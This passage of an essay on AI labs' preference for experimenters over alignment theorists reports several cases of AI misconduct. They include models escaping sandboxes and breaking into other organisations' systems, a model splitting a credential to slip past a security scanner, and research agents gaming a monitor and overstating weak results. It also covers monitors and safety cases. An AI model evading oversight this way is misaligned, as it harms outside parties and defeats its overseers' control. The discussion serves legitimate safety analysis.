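Delaney and colleagues assessed the safety-by-design category as a whole, but applying their test to agent foundations alone gives much the same answer. Customers choosing between Claude and ChatGPT are unlikely to have heard of agent foundations problems such as the five-and-ten problem. A striking theorem might impress technical recruits, as Delaney and colleagues think good interpretability work does, but mostly recruits of a kind the labs aren't looking for. A regulator can order a company to run a test by a certain date, but can't order it to find a satisfactory definition of agency. Such a definition also wouldn't obviously make the next Gemini better at writing code.

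The mathematics of trained networks does better on the same test, because a company that can predict how a network will learn can plan its training runs more efficiently. If business incentives explain the shortage of theorists, we would expect labs to neglect agent foundations much more than this kind of theory. But we would expect the same pattern if labs were avoiding work that is hard to judge, so the pattern can't show which explanation is right.

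A commercially valuable goal may not be enough to interest AI companies in theoretical research. Delaney and colleagues think honest AI would be extremely valuable to these companies, since customers could then rely on models for critical tasks. But they expect most companies to be less interested in current work on getting models to reveal what they know, because much of it is very theoretical and the field has not settled its basic concepts.

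Their analysis consists of informed judgements, not measurements of what managers respond to, and not all of its predictions have come true. In 2024 they expected companies to remain reluctant to study "model organisms of misalignment", models deliberately trained to misbehave, because the publicity could be alarming and a company that knew about a danger might be more likely to lose a negligence case. They acknowledged that Anthropic, which pioneered the method, might continue anyway.

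Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 real training environments in which models could get high scores by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and attack other organisations' systems. It was also willing to give advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic had obvious reasons not to publicise this, but the study also helped its reputation. Its released models behaved much less badly in the same cybersecurity simulations, and Anthropic credited much of the difference to its own quality control.

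Strauss and colleagues also think business incentives increasingly shape the labs' research, but they criticise companies for prioritising "theoretical" research, by which they mean studies of models in isolation, over research on what happens when people use the products. Companies have financial reasons not to look too hard for harms that could put off customers or invite regulation. Commercial pressure therefore favours experiments whose results the company can use or would be happy to publish, rather than experiments in general.

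### What people at the labs say

According to a comment on an internet forum, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao has said that the company is heavily biased towards safety work that also increases capabilities. This account is second-hand, so his exact wording and the context are uncertain. In the same discussion, someone claimed that safety teams at most labs mainly exist to reassure the public and to stop the kinds of disobedience that make models less useful. Someone replied that this was "very false" of Google DeepMind and Anthropic and "fairly false" of OpenAI, and thought a lot depended on whether a team looked for valuable safety work that the rest of the company would not resist, or just followed its incentives.

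That reply addressed a broader accusation than Gao's, so it doesn't show that Google DeepMind and Anthropic are free of the bias he described. *What just happened?*, a critical history of the field, argues that all three labs twisted the idea of alignment research towards boosting capabilities. If so, agent foundations would lose out, but so would any experiment that didn't help the product.

Farquhar and Shah expect their team at Google DeepMind to put increasing effort into implementation, mainly of deep alignment and control. They think the company's safety will soon depend especially on the control measures. Their team also tries to anticipate what regulators and other outsiders will need, such as measurements that work across companies and are hard to game. One result was a method for measuring AI progress over several years, which Epoch AI uses for its capability index.

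This work for governance is less than half of what the team does. The team also plans to keep investing in ways to align very powerful systems, because Farquhar and Shah know of no other approach that might keep working as AI improves. Outside demands therefore only partly determine the team's agenda, but a researcher who can't help with implementation will be useful for a shrinking part of that agenda.

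### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's large reassignment of staff to emergency security work came before these disclosures.

Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in early April, after deciding that its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that its defences had not kept up with its own use of AI agents. The effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers paused model training to work on safeguards and security. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. Its models' first break-in also happened in April, but it went undetected for roughly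 three months, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, so Anthropic could not have been reacting to it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response after the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, cut risky research workloads off from the internet, and monitored far more of its models' activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI mentions "substantial engineering work" and delays to frontier research, but does not mention moving staff.

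Neither company mentions theorists losing time or posts. The researchers Anthropic moved had been training models. But a manager who has been through such an emergency may well prefer to hire someone who could help in the next one. An interpretability researcher with strong engineering skills would be more help rebuilding a sandbox than a decision theorist.

Urgent work can also displace longer-term projects. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists safety goals with target dates, including "moonshot" research into unconventional forms of security. In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase of this research from 15 May to 30 September because it thought the same resources would do more for safety if used for ordinary security improvements. Theoretical alignment work without a target date would presumably be at least as easy to postpone as this security research.

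Incidents also give experimenters more to do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, used internally, that could work on one task for a very long time. When a scanner blocked it from using a login credential to reach other systems' private solutions to a problem, the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while the program was running, so that the scanner would not detect it. OpenAI paused access to the model, turned failures like this into new evaluations, improved the model's training, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI found that models that did better on the new evaluations were also safer in actual use.

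Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment as severe as its models showed in the break-ins. This fits Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 warning about relying on tests, and they might see it as support for doing more theory. Anthropic responded by adding more tests, including a hacking exercise with a faulty setup and no legitimate solution. This was reasonable, because an incident gives an experimenter a specific failure to reproduce. An incident may also convince a theorist that testing is inadequate, but it doesn't suggest what to prove next.

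The labs were already asking MATS for Iterators in 2024, before the incidents, so the incidents can't explain that earlier hiring. They are better evidence of how a lab chooses between urgent and long-term work.

### Legal deadlines

Laws create more regular deadlines. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers catastrophic risks from OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, from internal models that might get around human oversight. Under the EU rules, OpenAI has committed to reconsider its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It also has to revise a report if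 further training changes what a model can do.

In September, California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent evaluations and audits of AI systems. OpenAI supported both bills (The Business Times, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). On the same day, its chief global affairs officer also called for mandatory national requirements (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The company wants Congress to adopt testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and rules for reporting incidents.

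An auditor can check a test result or a security control against a standard, but nobody has a standard for progress in agent foundations. Nothing on OpenAI's list would require a lab to do such research, either. A company with a report due in six months will first make sure it has the people to produce it.

Legal duties don't explain well how the pattern began, though. Anthropic and OpenAI published policies in 2023 that tied their precautions to tests of dangerous capabilities, well before California passed its audit laws. OpenAI says its internal practices still go beyond what the law requires. The labs may have influenced the law as much as it influenced them, because legislators could more easily ask for evaluations once companies had shown how to run them. If so, the law mainly makes it harder for labs to move away from a kind of research they had already chosen.

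### Could safety cases create a demand for theory?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. A company can publish test results without explaining why they show that a model is safe, but a safety case must include that explanation. The explanation might require theory, particularly where the model will face situations that nobody can test.

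On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubted that safety arguments for AI could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

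*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by the Chinese journalist 卜 (Bu), describes how the process in OpenAI's guidelines would work. The documentation has to cover the model's alignment training, sandboxing and monitoring. A different employee then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

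Theorists might be good at writing the dissenting report, since they are used to looking for hidden assumptions. The evidence in the case itself would come mostly from engineers and experimenters. They would check training data for tasks that reward cheating, attack the sandboxes, and test whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. After a serious incident, researchers would look for the cause by changing parts of the training or rerunning the model.

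OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases. The assurance it describes comes from tests, sandboxes and monitoring. For example, teams of its strongest models try to escape their sandboxes and reach the internet.

Anthropic's arguments rest on similar evidence. In 2024 Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model that might be able to cause a catastrophe and deliberately underperform on tests. In February 2026 it wrote that, for its real models, its alignment assessments and monitoring were enough to argue that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. By August it had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

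Neither company has publicly described a safety case that rests on a theorem. An unpublished safety case might, but a company that had proved its model safe would have good reason to say so.

A theorem could still support part of a safety case. Suppose a lab claims that a model it trained through debate will answer honestly. A theorist might prove that honesty is the winning strategy for ideal debaters. The lab would then need evidence that training had brought the real model close to that strategy, that the human judges were reliable enough, and that the questions could be split into simpler ones in the way the theorem assumed. Most of this evidence would have to come from experiments, so a lab that hired one theorist for such a case might also need several experimenters.

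Proofs may be easier to use for sandboxes, because engineers can state precisely what the software must prevent, such as any connection to the internet. A lab that wanted such proofs would hire specialists in formal verification, who would not need to know agent foundations.

Whether labs hire more theorists will depend largely on what reviewers accept as evidence. Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks OpenAI's plan would be a great improvement if fully implemented, though he isn't sure it would be enough. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint safety standards body by early 2027. If that body accepts good test results and working monitors as evidence, safety cases will mostly create jobs for experimenters. Labs would have more reason to hire theorists if the body also asked why a model that behaves well in tests should behave well elsewhere,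 because answering that would require a theory of generalisation, which Pachocki says nobody has.

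## Short timelines and the plan to leave theory to AI systems

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, doubts that researchers will develop a theory of generalisation soon without help from more powerful AI. A manager who agrees has reason not to hire a theorist, because the theory may arrive too late to matter and an AI system may be able to produce it anyway.

### A deadline for slow work

Suppose alignment research is useful only if researchers finish it before some deadline, such as the date when a company builds an AI system too powerful to correct. Let T be the number of years until the deadline and m the average number of years a project takes. A simple formula for the chance of finishing in time is

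P = 1 − exp(−T/m)

This assumes that researchers are equally likely to finish in any given month, however long they have worked on the project. The table uses invented inputs to compare a theory programme that takes ten years on average with an experiment that takes one.

| Years until the deadline | Chance of finishing the theory | Chance of finishing the experiment | How many times as valuable the theory must be |
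|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 14% | 78% | 5.6 |
| 3 | 26% | 95% | 3.7 |
| 15 | 78% | almost 100% | 1.3 |

The last column is the experiment's chance divided by the theory's. With three years left, a finished theory would have to be worth 3.7 times as much as a finished experiment for the two projects to have equal expected value. As the deadline approaches, this factor rises towards ten, the ratio of the two projects' durations.

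Nobody knows T, and this uncertainty strengthens the case for theory. Suppose a manager thinks that three years and 15 years are equally likely. The theory then has a 52% chance of being ready in time and the experiment a 98% chance, so the theory needs to be only 1.9 times as valuable as the experiment to have the same expected value. The discount on theory becomes severe only if the manager is fairly confident that the deadline is close.

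The formula gives a ten-year programme a 26% chance of finishing within three years, which is probably too high for a programme that has to solve several problems in sequence. But it assigns no value to unfinished theory, even though a good definition might help whoever continues the work, including an AI system.

It also compares a single experiment with a single theory programme, although an experimenter who finishes early can start another. On average, an experimenter would finish three experiments in three years and 15 in 15 years, while a theorist would finish 0.3 of a programme in three years and 1.5 programmes in 15. If every new experiment is as valuable as the last, a theoretical result has to be ten times as valuable as an experimental one for the two kinds of work to be equally valuable, whatever the deadline, so short timelines make no difference. Short timelines matter most when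 a lab needs one particular result in time.

### How close the deadline might be

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, about a year and a half away. In the AI Futures forecast mentioned earlier, AI speeds up software research 84-fold inside a leading lab by February 2029. Organisations that MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, or between late 2027 and late 2030.

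These dates span about three years, but they refer to different events. An automated researcher might arrive long before any system that people could not correct. A company's target is also not a neutral forecast. The dates come from people who work on frontier AI or its risks, so the full range of opinion is probably wider. Carlsmith does not predict a date, but thinks it would be unwise to count on long timelines.

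A short deadline counts against slow work of any kind, but theory isn't always slow. Brown-Cohen, Irving and their colleagues published new results on AI debate in 2023, 2025 and 2026. If such a project takes two years on average, it has a 78% chance of finishing within three years, and it needs to be only 1.2 times as valuable as the one-year experiment to match its expected value. Short timelines therefore give labs little reason to avoid hiring complexity theorists.

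Agent foundations research is more vulnerable to short timelines. MIRI closed its agent foundations team after concluding that alignment research was going too slowly. MIRI valued theory more than any lab does, so its decision is good evidence that beliefs about timing can end theoretical work, though MIRI was also pessimistic about experiments. Short timelines would affect everyone in the field, so they could also help explain why organizations outside the labs prefer experimenters.

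### Automating the researchers

OpenAI says that in September 2026 it reached an intermediate goal, an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, the system planned for 2028 would be able to set its own research questions and need less supervision. OpenAI says such a system could also work on safety and alignment.

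For now, people at OpenAI set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. When AI agents succeeded at tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention more than half the time. Very little of what the agents write is high-level planning.

If it succeeds, the plan may also leave less time for slow research, because an automated researcher would speed up work on capabilities as well as safety. OpenAI says it cannot assume that alignment will keep pace. Kahn finds the argument in Pachocki's essay circular, because its strongest reason for quickly training much smarter models is the need to build defences against such models.

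Expecting AI to take over research doesn't by itself favour hiring experimenters over theorists. If a lab thinks AI will do all its research from 2028, it can expect only about 18 months of work from a new hire of either kind.

### Carlsmith's reason to start with experiments

Carlsmith wants developers to aim for AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Making a superintelligence safe could take a huge amount of work, and human researchers may be too few and too slow to do it while AI is accelerating its own development. Carlsmith thinks a safe automated researcher is probably much easier to build than a safe superintelligence, and it can't be harder, because a safe superintelligence would also count as a safe automated researcher.

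He takes the idea from a 2022 proposal by Jan Leike, then at OpenAI and now at Anthropic. Unlike this year's security incidents, the idea is old enough to have influenced the preferences labs reported to MATS in 2024.

Developers can automate work more easily when they can tell whether it was done well. They can then train a system directly on that judgement, notice problems and try again. Otherwise the system may cheat, tell reviewers what they already believe, or produce work that nobody knows how to assess. Carlsmith thinks people are much better at evaluating experiments than conceptual research, and that the easiest work to evaluate is work that improves a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text.

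He would therefore automate experimental alignment research first, and use it to find better ways of evaluating the rest. Many AI experimenters could test ways of helping people judge difficult work, such as debates between AI systems or splitting a question into smaller ones. They could also look for signs of deception inside a model, or study how its behaviour on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't. If this worked, people might have good reason to trust an AI system's conceptual research even where they could not verify its conclusions directly.

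This gives a lab a reason to hire experimenters now, since they would build and test the first automated researchers. Carlsmith still expects a safe superintelligence to require more conceptual research, and he is only "cautiously optimistic" that the first automated alignment researchers won't depend on major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

He also favors proofs much more than the labs do in their hiring. He groups formal methods with experiments as good ways of evaluating research, so a lab following his advice would automate proofs early too. The part of theory he would leave until later is deciding whether a definition captures what matters about real AI.

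### What AI researchers have managed so far

Anthropic has tried automating some of its experimenters' work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They reported that the agents outperformed human researchers. They also said that their team had many more exciting ideas for research than people to pursue them.

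In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 a larger set of problems. The agents had to train small open-weight models out of ten faults:

- giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs;
- obeying harmful requests in disguise;
- following instructions hidden in data;
- seeking power;
- deceiving people;
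- making claims that a source does not support;
- social bias;
- violating privacy;
- exploiting a flawed measure of success;
- concealing uncertainty.

Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program tested it. The agents shared what they learned and tried again.

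Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect result. They combined three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of one gap and 20% of another would score 40% instead of 50%. A method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the result on any one benchmark. The best methods' scores ranged from 26% for the fault of giving in to users to 96% for exploiting flawed measures. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

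For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

On deception, Anthropic compares the agents' 85% with 20% for the average human proposal. It is fairer to compare the best method from each group, and the best agent method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues recommend that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

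The agents mostly worked as an Iterator does. For the fault of giving in to users, 98% of their methods used the same published technique. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

A version of the paper with a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), calls such tasks comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks chosen in advance measure whether a fix works. The results support Carlsmith's view that measurable work is easy to automate, but they do not test his claim that automating it will help people judge conceptual research.

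Agents did much worse on open-ended questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on the same Claude model on the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional credit for experiments. Each completed all the engineering without help and wrote a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers as conference submissions and rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

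The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research. They left more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar results, though the tests did not include either company's newest models. Still, the agents failed to choose what would settle a question and to recognise a dead end, and a theorist needs both skills.

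### Proofs from machines

Results in mathematics are more direct evidence of what AI might do for theory. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on long-standing open problems. In October 2026, the company released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing.

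International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the papers include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is a major open question in complexity theory, the field behind the theorems on AI debate. Mathematicians have not confirmed the proof, and the advisory group OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the results. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, but OpenAI says some of the others could contain errors.

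If many of these proofs are correct, AI could make theory more attractive to a lab that expects a short deadline. Suppose AI cut the ten-year theory programme to two years, while the experiment still took one year because training a model takes time and chips. With three years left, the theory would have to be only 1.2 times as valuable as the experiment, down from 3.7 times.

But OpenAI gave its model problems to solve, whereas alignment theorists often disagree about what to prove. A lab would still need someone who could pose the right problem and recognise when a formal statement failed to capture it.

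The labs can probably attract mathematicians. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that some are leaving universities for OpenAI, Google and start-ups. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, says companies are interested in mathematics because they believe that combining machine learning with mathematical precision is the key to general intelligence. Hiring mathematicians for that purpose would not necessarily create jobs in alignment theory.

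### Who would check the AI theorists?

In 2016, Open Philanthropy struggled to find people who could judge MIRI's theory. A lab with no theorists would have the same trouble judging theory from an AI system, which would probably produce much more of it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI make a broader version of this objection in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). One of them, Geoffrey Irving, helped invent AI debate. They argue that automated research could convince a company that a dangerous model was safe even if no AI system was trying to deceive anyone.

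Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly in systematic ways. Training a system to win human approval tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. Such tasks, in their view, include deciding what an experiment shows about alignment and combining many results into one estimate of risk, but not mathematical proof.

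For example, suppose, using invented numbers, that ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and that each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance of all ten being wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models acquire their personalities, and that theory has a 20% chance of being false, the chance of all ten being wrong could be about 20%. Bowkis and colleagues use the persona selection model as an example of such a shared assumption.

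Physicists often correct errors of judgement through later experiments. Alignment researchers might discover theirs only after a company had deployed a misaligned system.

Carlsmith anticipates part of this objection, so he wants AI experimenters to improve evaluation methods before people rely on AI for conceptual work. He also points out that his plan needs people to judge research of the quality that top human experts produce, not the output of a superintelligence. Anyone who expects humans to solve alignment unaided must already believe that humans can recognise good alignment research. But he acknowledges that people often have independent evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer.

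Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing evaluation methods are adequate. Debate, for instance, breaks a claim into steps linked by deduction, whereas a safety assessment has to combine uncertain and related pieces of evidence. More experiments on debate would not solve this problem unless someone designed a protocol that could handle it.

Their objection applies to experiments as well, since people have to interpret the results, so it doesn't straightforwardly support hiring theorists. But among other remedies, they propose a better understanding of generalisation, possibly through learning theory, and new protocols for supervising AI. Both would be most useful before a lab hands its research over to AI. If they are right, a lab that expects AI to write nearly all its proofs should still employ a few theorists before then, to develop these methods and judge what the AI produces.

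### The expected rise of Connectors

Most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed in late 2025 thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily work of running experiments. John Teichman, who conducted the interviews, later wrote that labs still wanted Iterators but admitted that AI would largely replace Iterators' skills in a few years. The labs were looking for someone closer to a mix of the two, or at least for Iterators with "extreme research taste".

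This forecast fits the experiments with AI agents, in which the agents were good at carrying out a plan but poor at choosing one. When a reader asked how well MATS's 2024 findings had held up, Teichman said MATS had not specifically checked. His impression was that its three types of researcher still made sense but the emphasis was shifting.

Any advantage for Connectors could also be brief. The two years end in late 2027, a few months before OpenAI hopes to have a system that sets its own research questions.

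A rise in demand for Connectors would not necessarily help theorists. A mathematician who could direct AI systems to prove theorems but had never trained a neural network would probably not have met the engineering requirement that Google DeepMind's safety team set in July 2026.

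## Doubts that theories of ideal agents apply to trained networks

Even a lab with plenty of time and good judges of mathematics might hire nobody in agent foundations, because its managers might think that theorems about ideal agents reveal little about neural networks. This explanation concerns the theory itself, unlike those based on compute, deadlines and regulation. Open Philanthropy's advisers, including Amodei, raised this doubt in their 2016 review of MIRI, before most of the labs' current hiring.

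### What a coherence theorem offers

The best-known theorem about ideal agents dates from the 1940s, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied choices between lotteries. A lottery gives each of several outcomes with a known probability. They assumed four things about an agent's preferences:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
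- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that might give A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

For any such agent, one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is

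EU = p₁U(o₁) + p₂U(o₂) + …

where p₁ is the probability of outcome o₁, and so on. Suppose the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst 0. If the agent is indifferent between a third outcome and a 70% chance of the best (with the worst otherwise), the third outcome has a utility of 0.7. The agent must then prefer it to a 60% chance of the best.

Coherence arguments try to show that an agent whose preferences break the rules of expected utility theory would lose out by its own standards. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for any swap it prefers. It starts with tea. A trader swaps the tea for juice, the juice for coffee and the coffee for tea, charging a penny each time. The agent has its tea back but is three pence poorer, and the trader can start again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

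A similar trick works against an agent that violates independence. This agent prefers tea to coffee, and holds a ticket that gives it tea if a coin lands heads and juice if it lands tails. But it would rather have a ticket for coffee on heads and juice on tails, so it pays a penny to switch. If the coin lands heads, it gets coffee and pays another penny to swap it for tea. Either way, it ends up with the drink its first ticket would have given it, and less money.

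The usual conclusion of coherence arguments is that an agent nobody can exploit acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Shah (2018) criticised this reasoning in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, but first explained why it appeals to people who worry about superintelligence. If people could spot an exploitable inconsistency in an agent much smarter than they are, the agent could presumably spot it too and remove it. Researchers could therefore study expected-utility maximisers without knowing how anyone will build a superintelligence. In its technical research agenda, MIRI sought this general kind of theoretical knowledge so that agents would behave as intended even in situations their programmers had never envisioned.

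### Trained networks need not meet the assumptions

Nobody trains language models to satisfy the four assumptions, and models break them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to choose between pairs of tasks and found that several were strongly biased by which option came first.

An agent can also violate completeness without being exploitable. Suppose it has no preference between a job in Paris and one in Tokyo, and adding £100 to the Paris job would not make it prefer Paris. It might swap Paris plus £100 for Tokyo, and later swap Tokyo for Paris without the £100, leaving it £100 worse off. But it can avoid this by remembering the options it has given up and refusing anything worse than one of them. It then never has to decide how Paris compares with Tokyo, and the theorem does not apply to it.

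Defenders of the theory can make a weaker claim about tendencies. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence arguments do give some reason to expect goal-directed AI, against Shah's view that they don't. The pressure towards goal-directedness could come from training, since a developer who rewards a model for results will penalise strategies that run in circles and waste resources, whether or not the model objects to them. It is not obvious that the pressure also comes from the agent, because the tea drinker sees every swap as an improvement.

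This reply is plausible, but it changes how a lab can use the theorem. If training pushes models towards coherence, researchers have to measure how coherent a particular model has become, which is work for an empirical researcher.

### Almost any behaviour maximises something

Shah's main objection is that maximising expected utility may not rule anything out. Take a robot that does nothing but twitch. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the robot's next action, and define

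U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The robot gets the highest possible score at every step, so it perfectly maximises this utility function. The same construction works for any fixed way of behaving, including buying the same cup of tea over and over. Shah therefore calls expected-utility maximisation "a vacuous constraint" on a superintelligent system.

The dangers people associate with such systems mostly come from goals. A system trying to bring about some state of the world may benefit from gathering resources or stopping people from changing its aims. The twitching robot has no use for either. Shah points out that Stephen Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives*, a classic source for these worries, starts by assuming that an AI has goals, an assumption the theorem does not justify.

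Shah's critics have mostly accepted the logic of his argument. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) calls the argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

The theorem regains some content if utilities can depend only on the state of the world, and not on how the agent got there. Circular trading then leaves the agent in the same state with less money, which is worse if it values money. Shah replies that we first need a reason to think an AI will care about states of the world. Any such reason would already be an argument for goal-directed AI, so the theorem would add little.

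Another reply is that real systems must follow some simpler pattern, such as pursuing a goal, because a system that did something arbitrary after every possible history would need a table of instructions larger than the physical universe. But twitching is also a simple pattern, and excluding it requires the further assumption that nobody would pay to build a superintelligent twitching machine. Shah accepts that assumption and thinks people may well build goal-directed AI because they want results. He argues that this is a fact about people and how they train AI, which nobody can derive from the theorem.

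Shah helps run Google DeepMind's safety team, and his objection gives the team little reason to hire someone to prove more coherence theorems. The team could still have reason to hire a theorist who wants to find out when training produces goals. The objection also doesn't rule out studying ideal agents as a simple case. Some theorists compare this to learning about atoms before molecules, which makes sense if real AI systems turn out to be made of parts that resemble ideal agents.

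### Unlimited computation and real machines

Daniel Dewey doubted that theories of ideal agents would apply to trained networks. In 2017, after Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI, he wrote up his own view of the institute's work on "highly reliable agent designs". He understood this work as an attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles, leaving efficiency for later. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, call it one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

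He agreed with much of MIRI's case. He thought ideals such as AIXI were unsatisfying for roughly the reasons MIRI gave, and that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he could not find an example of anyone using such a complete description to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI was the closest precedent, and engineers did not seem to have applied it. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers did tell him, however, that it had inspired their work.

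Dewey also expected that turning an ideal agent into a machine would be difficult, because engineers would have to approximate the ideal, and the approximation might need too much computation to run or lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. One might describe a network that predicts its next input as an approximation to the ideal predictor inside AIXI. That description could be correct and still not help anyone work out why the network fails.

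He estimated about a 20% chance that MIRI's programme would significantly help people build aligned AI, if the work reached maturity and there was relatively little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% after accounting for other research, because he thought developers could train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He thought a system limited to reasoning steps that people would endorse would be much less likely to reach a disastrous decision. Labs have since relied heavily on training with human feedback, although they usually judge a model's answers rather than each step of its reasoning.

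Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, replied that AIXI had little influence because it mostly combined ideas the field already used, such as searching a tree of possible actions and favouring simple hypotheses. He thought the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes offered better precedents. Engineers use Bayesian reasoning to justify and improve methods that only approximate it, and Soares hoped a good theory of logical uncertainty would be useful in the same way. He also thought it would be especially hard to improvise a way of directing an AI system's reasoning late in its development.

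The disagreement is partly about what counts as applying a theory. If engineers need equations that describe their network, the lack of precedents Dewey points to is strong evidence against MIRI's approach. If they only need clearer concepts, a theory could help without describing any network accurately. But it is much harder to tell whether clearer concepts have helped, and a hiring manager might reasonably want an example of a theory helping.

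Much of Dewey's remaining hope for the programme came from the possibility that advanced AI would differ greatly from the machine learning of 2017. Today's frontier models are still neural networks, so by his reasoning the programme now looks less promising than it did then. Even with his estimate at 10%, he wanted some of the work to continue, partly because few other people would do it.

### Habits, goals and the need for evidence

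Training might also produce something that ideal-agent theory does not describe. A language model that apologises whenever a user complains may do so because apologies followed complaints in its training text and people rated them highly, without having any goal that the apology serves. When circumstances change, a system with a goal will look for a new way to reach it, whereas a habit may continue or break down.

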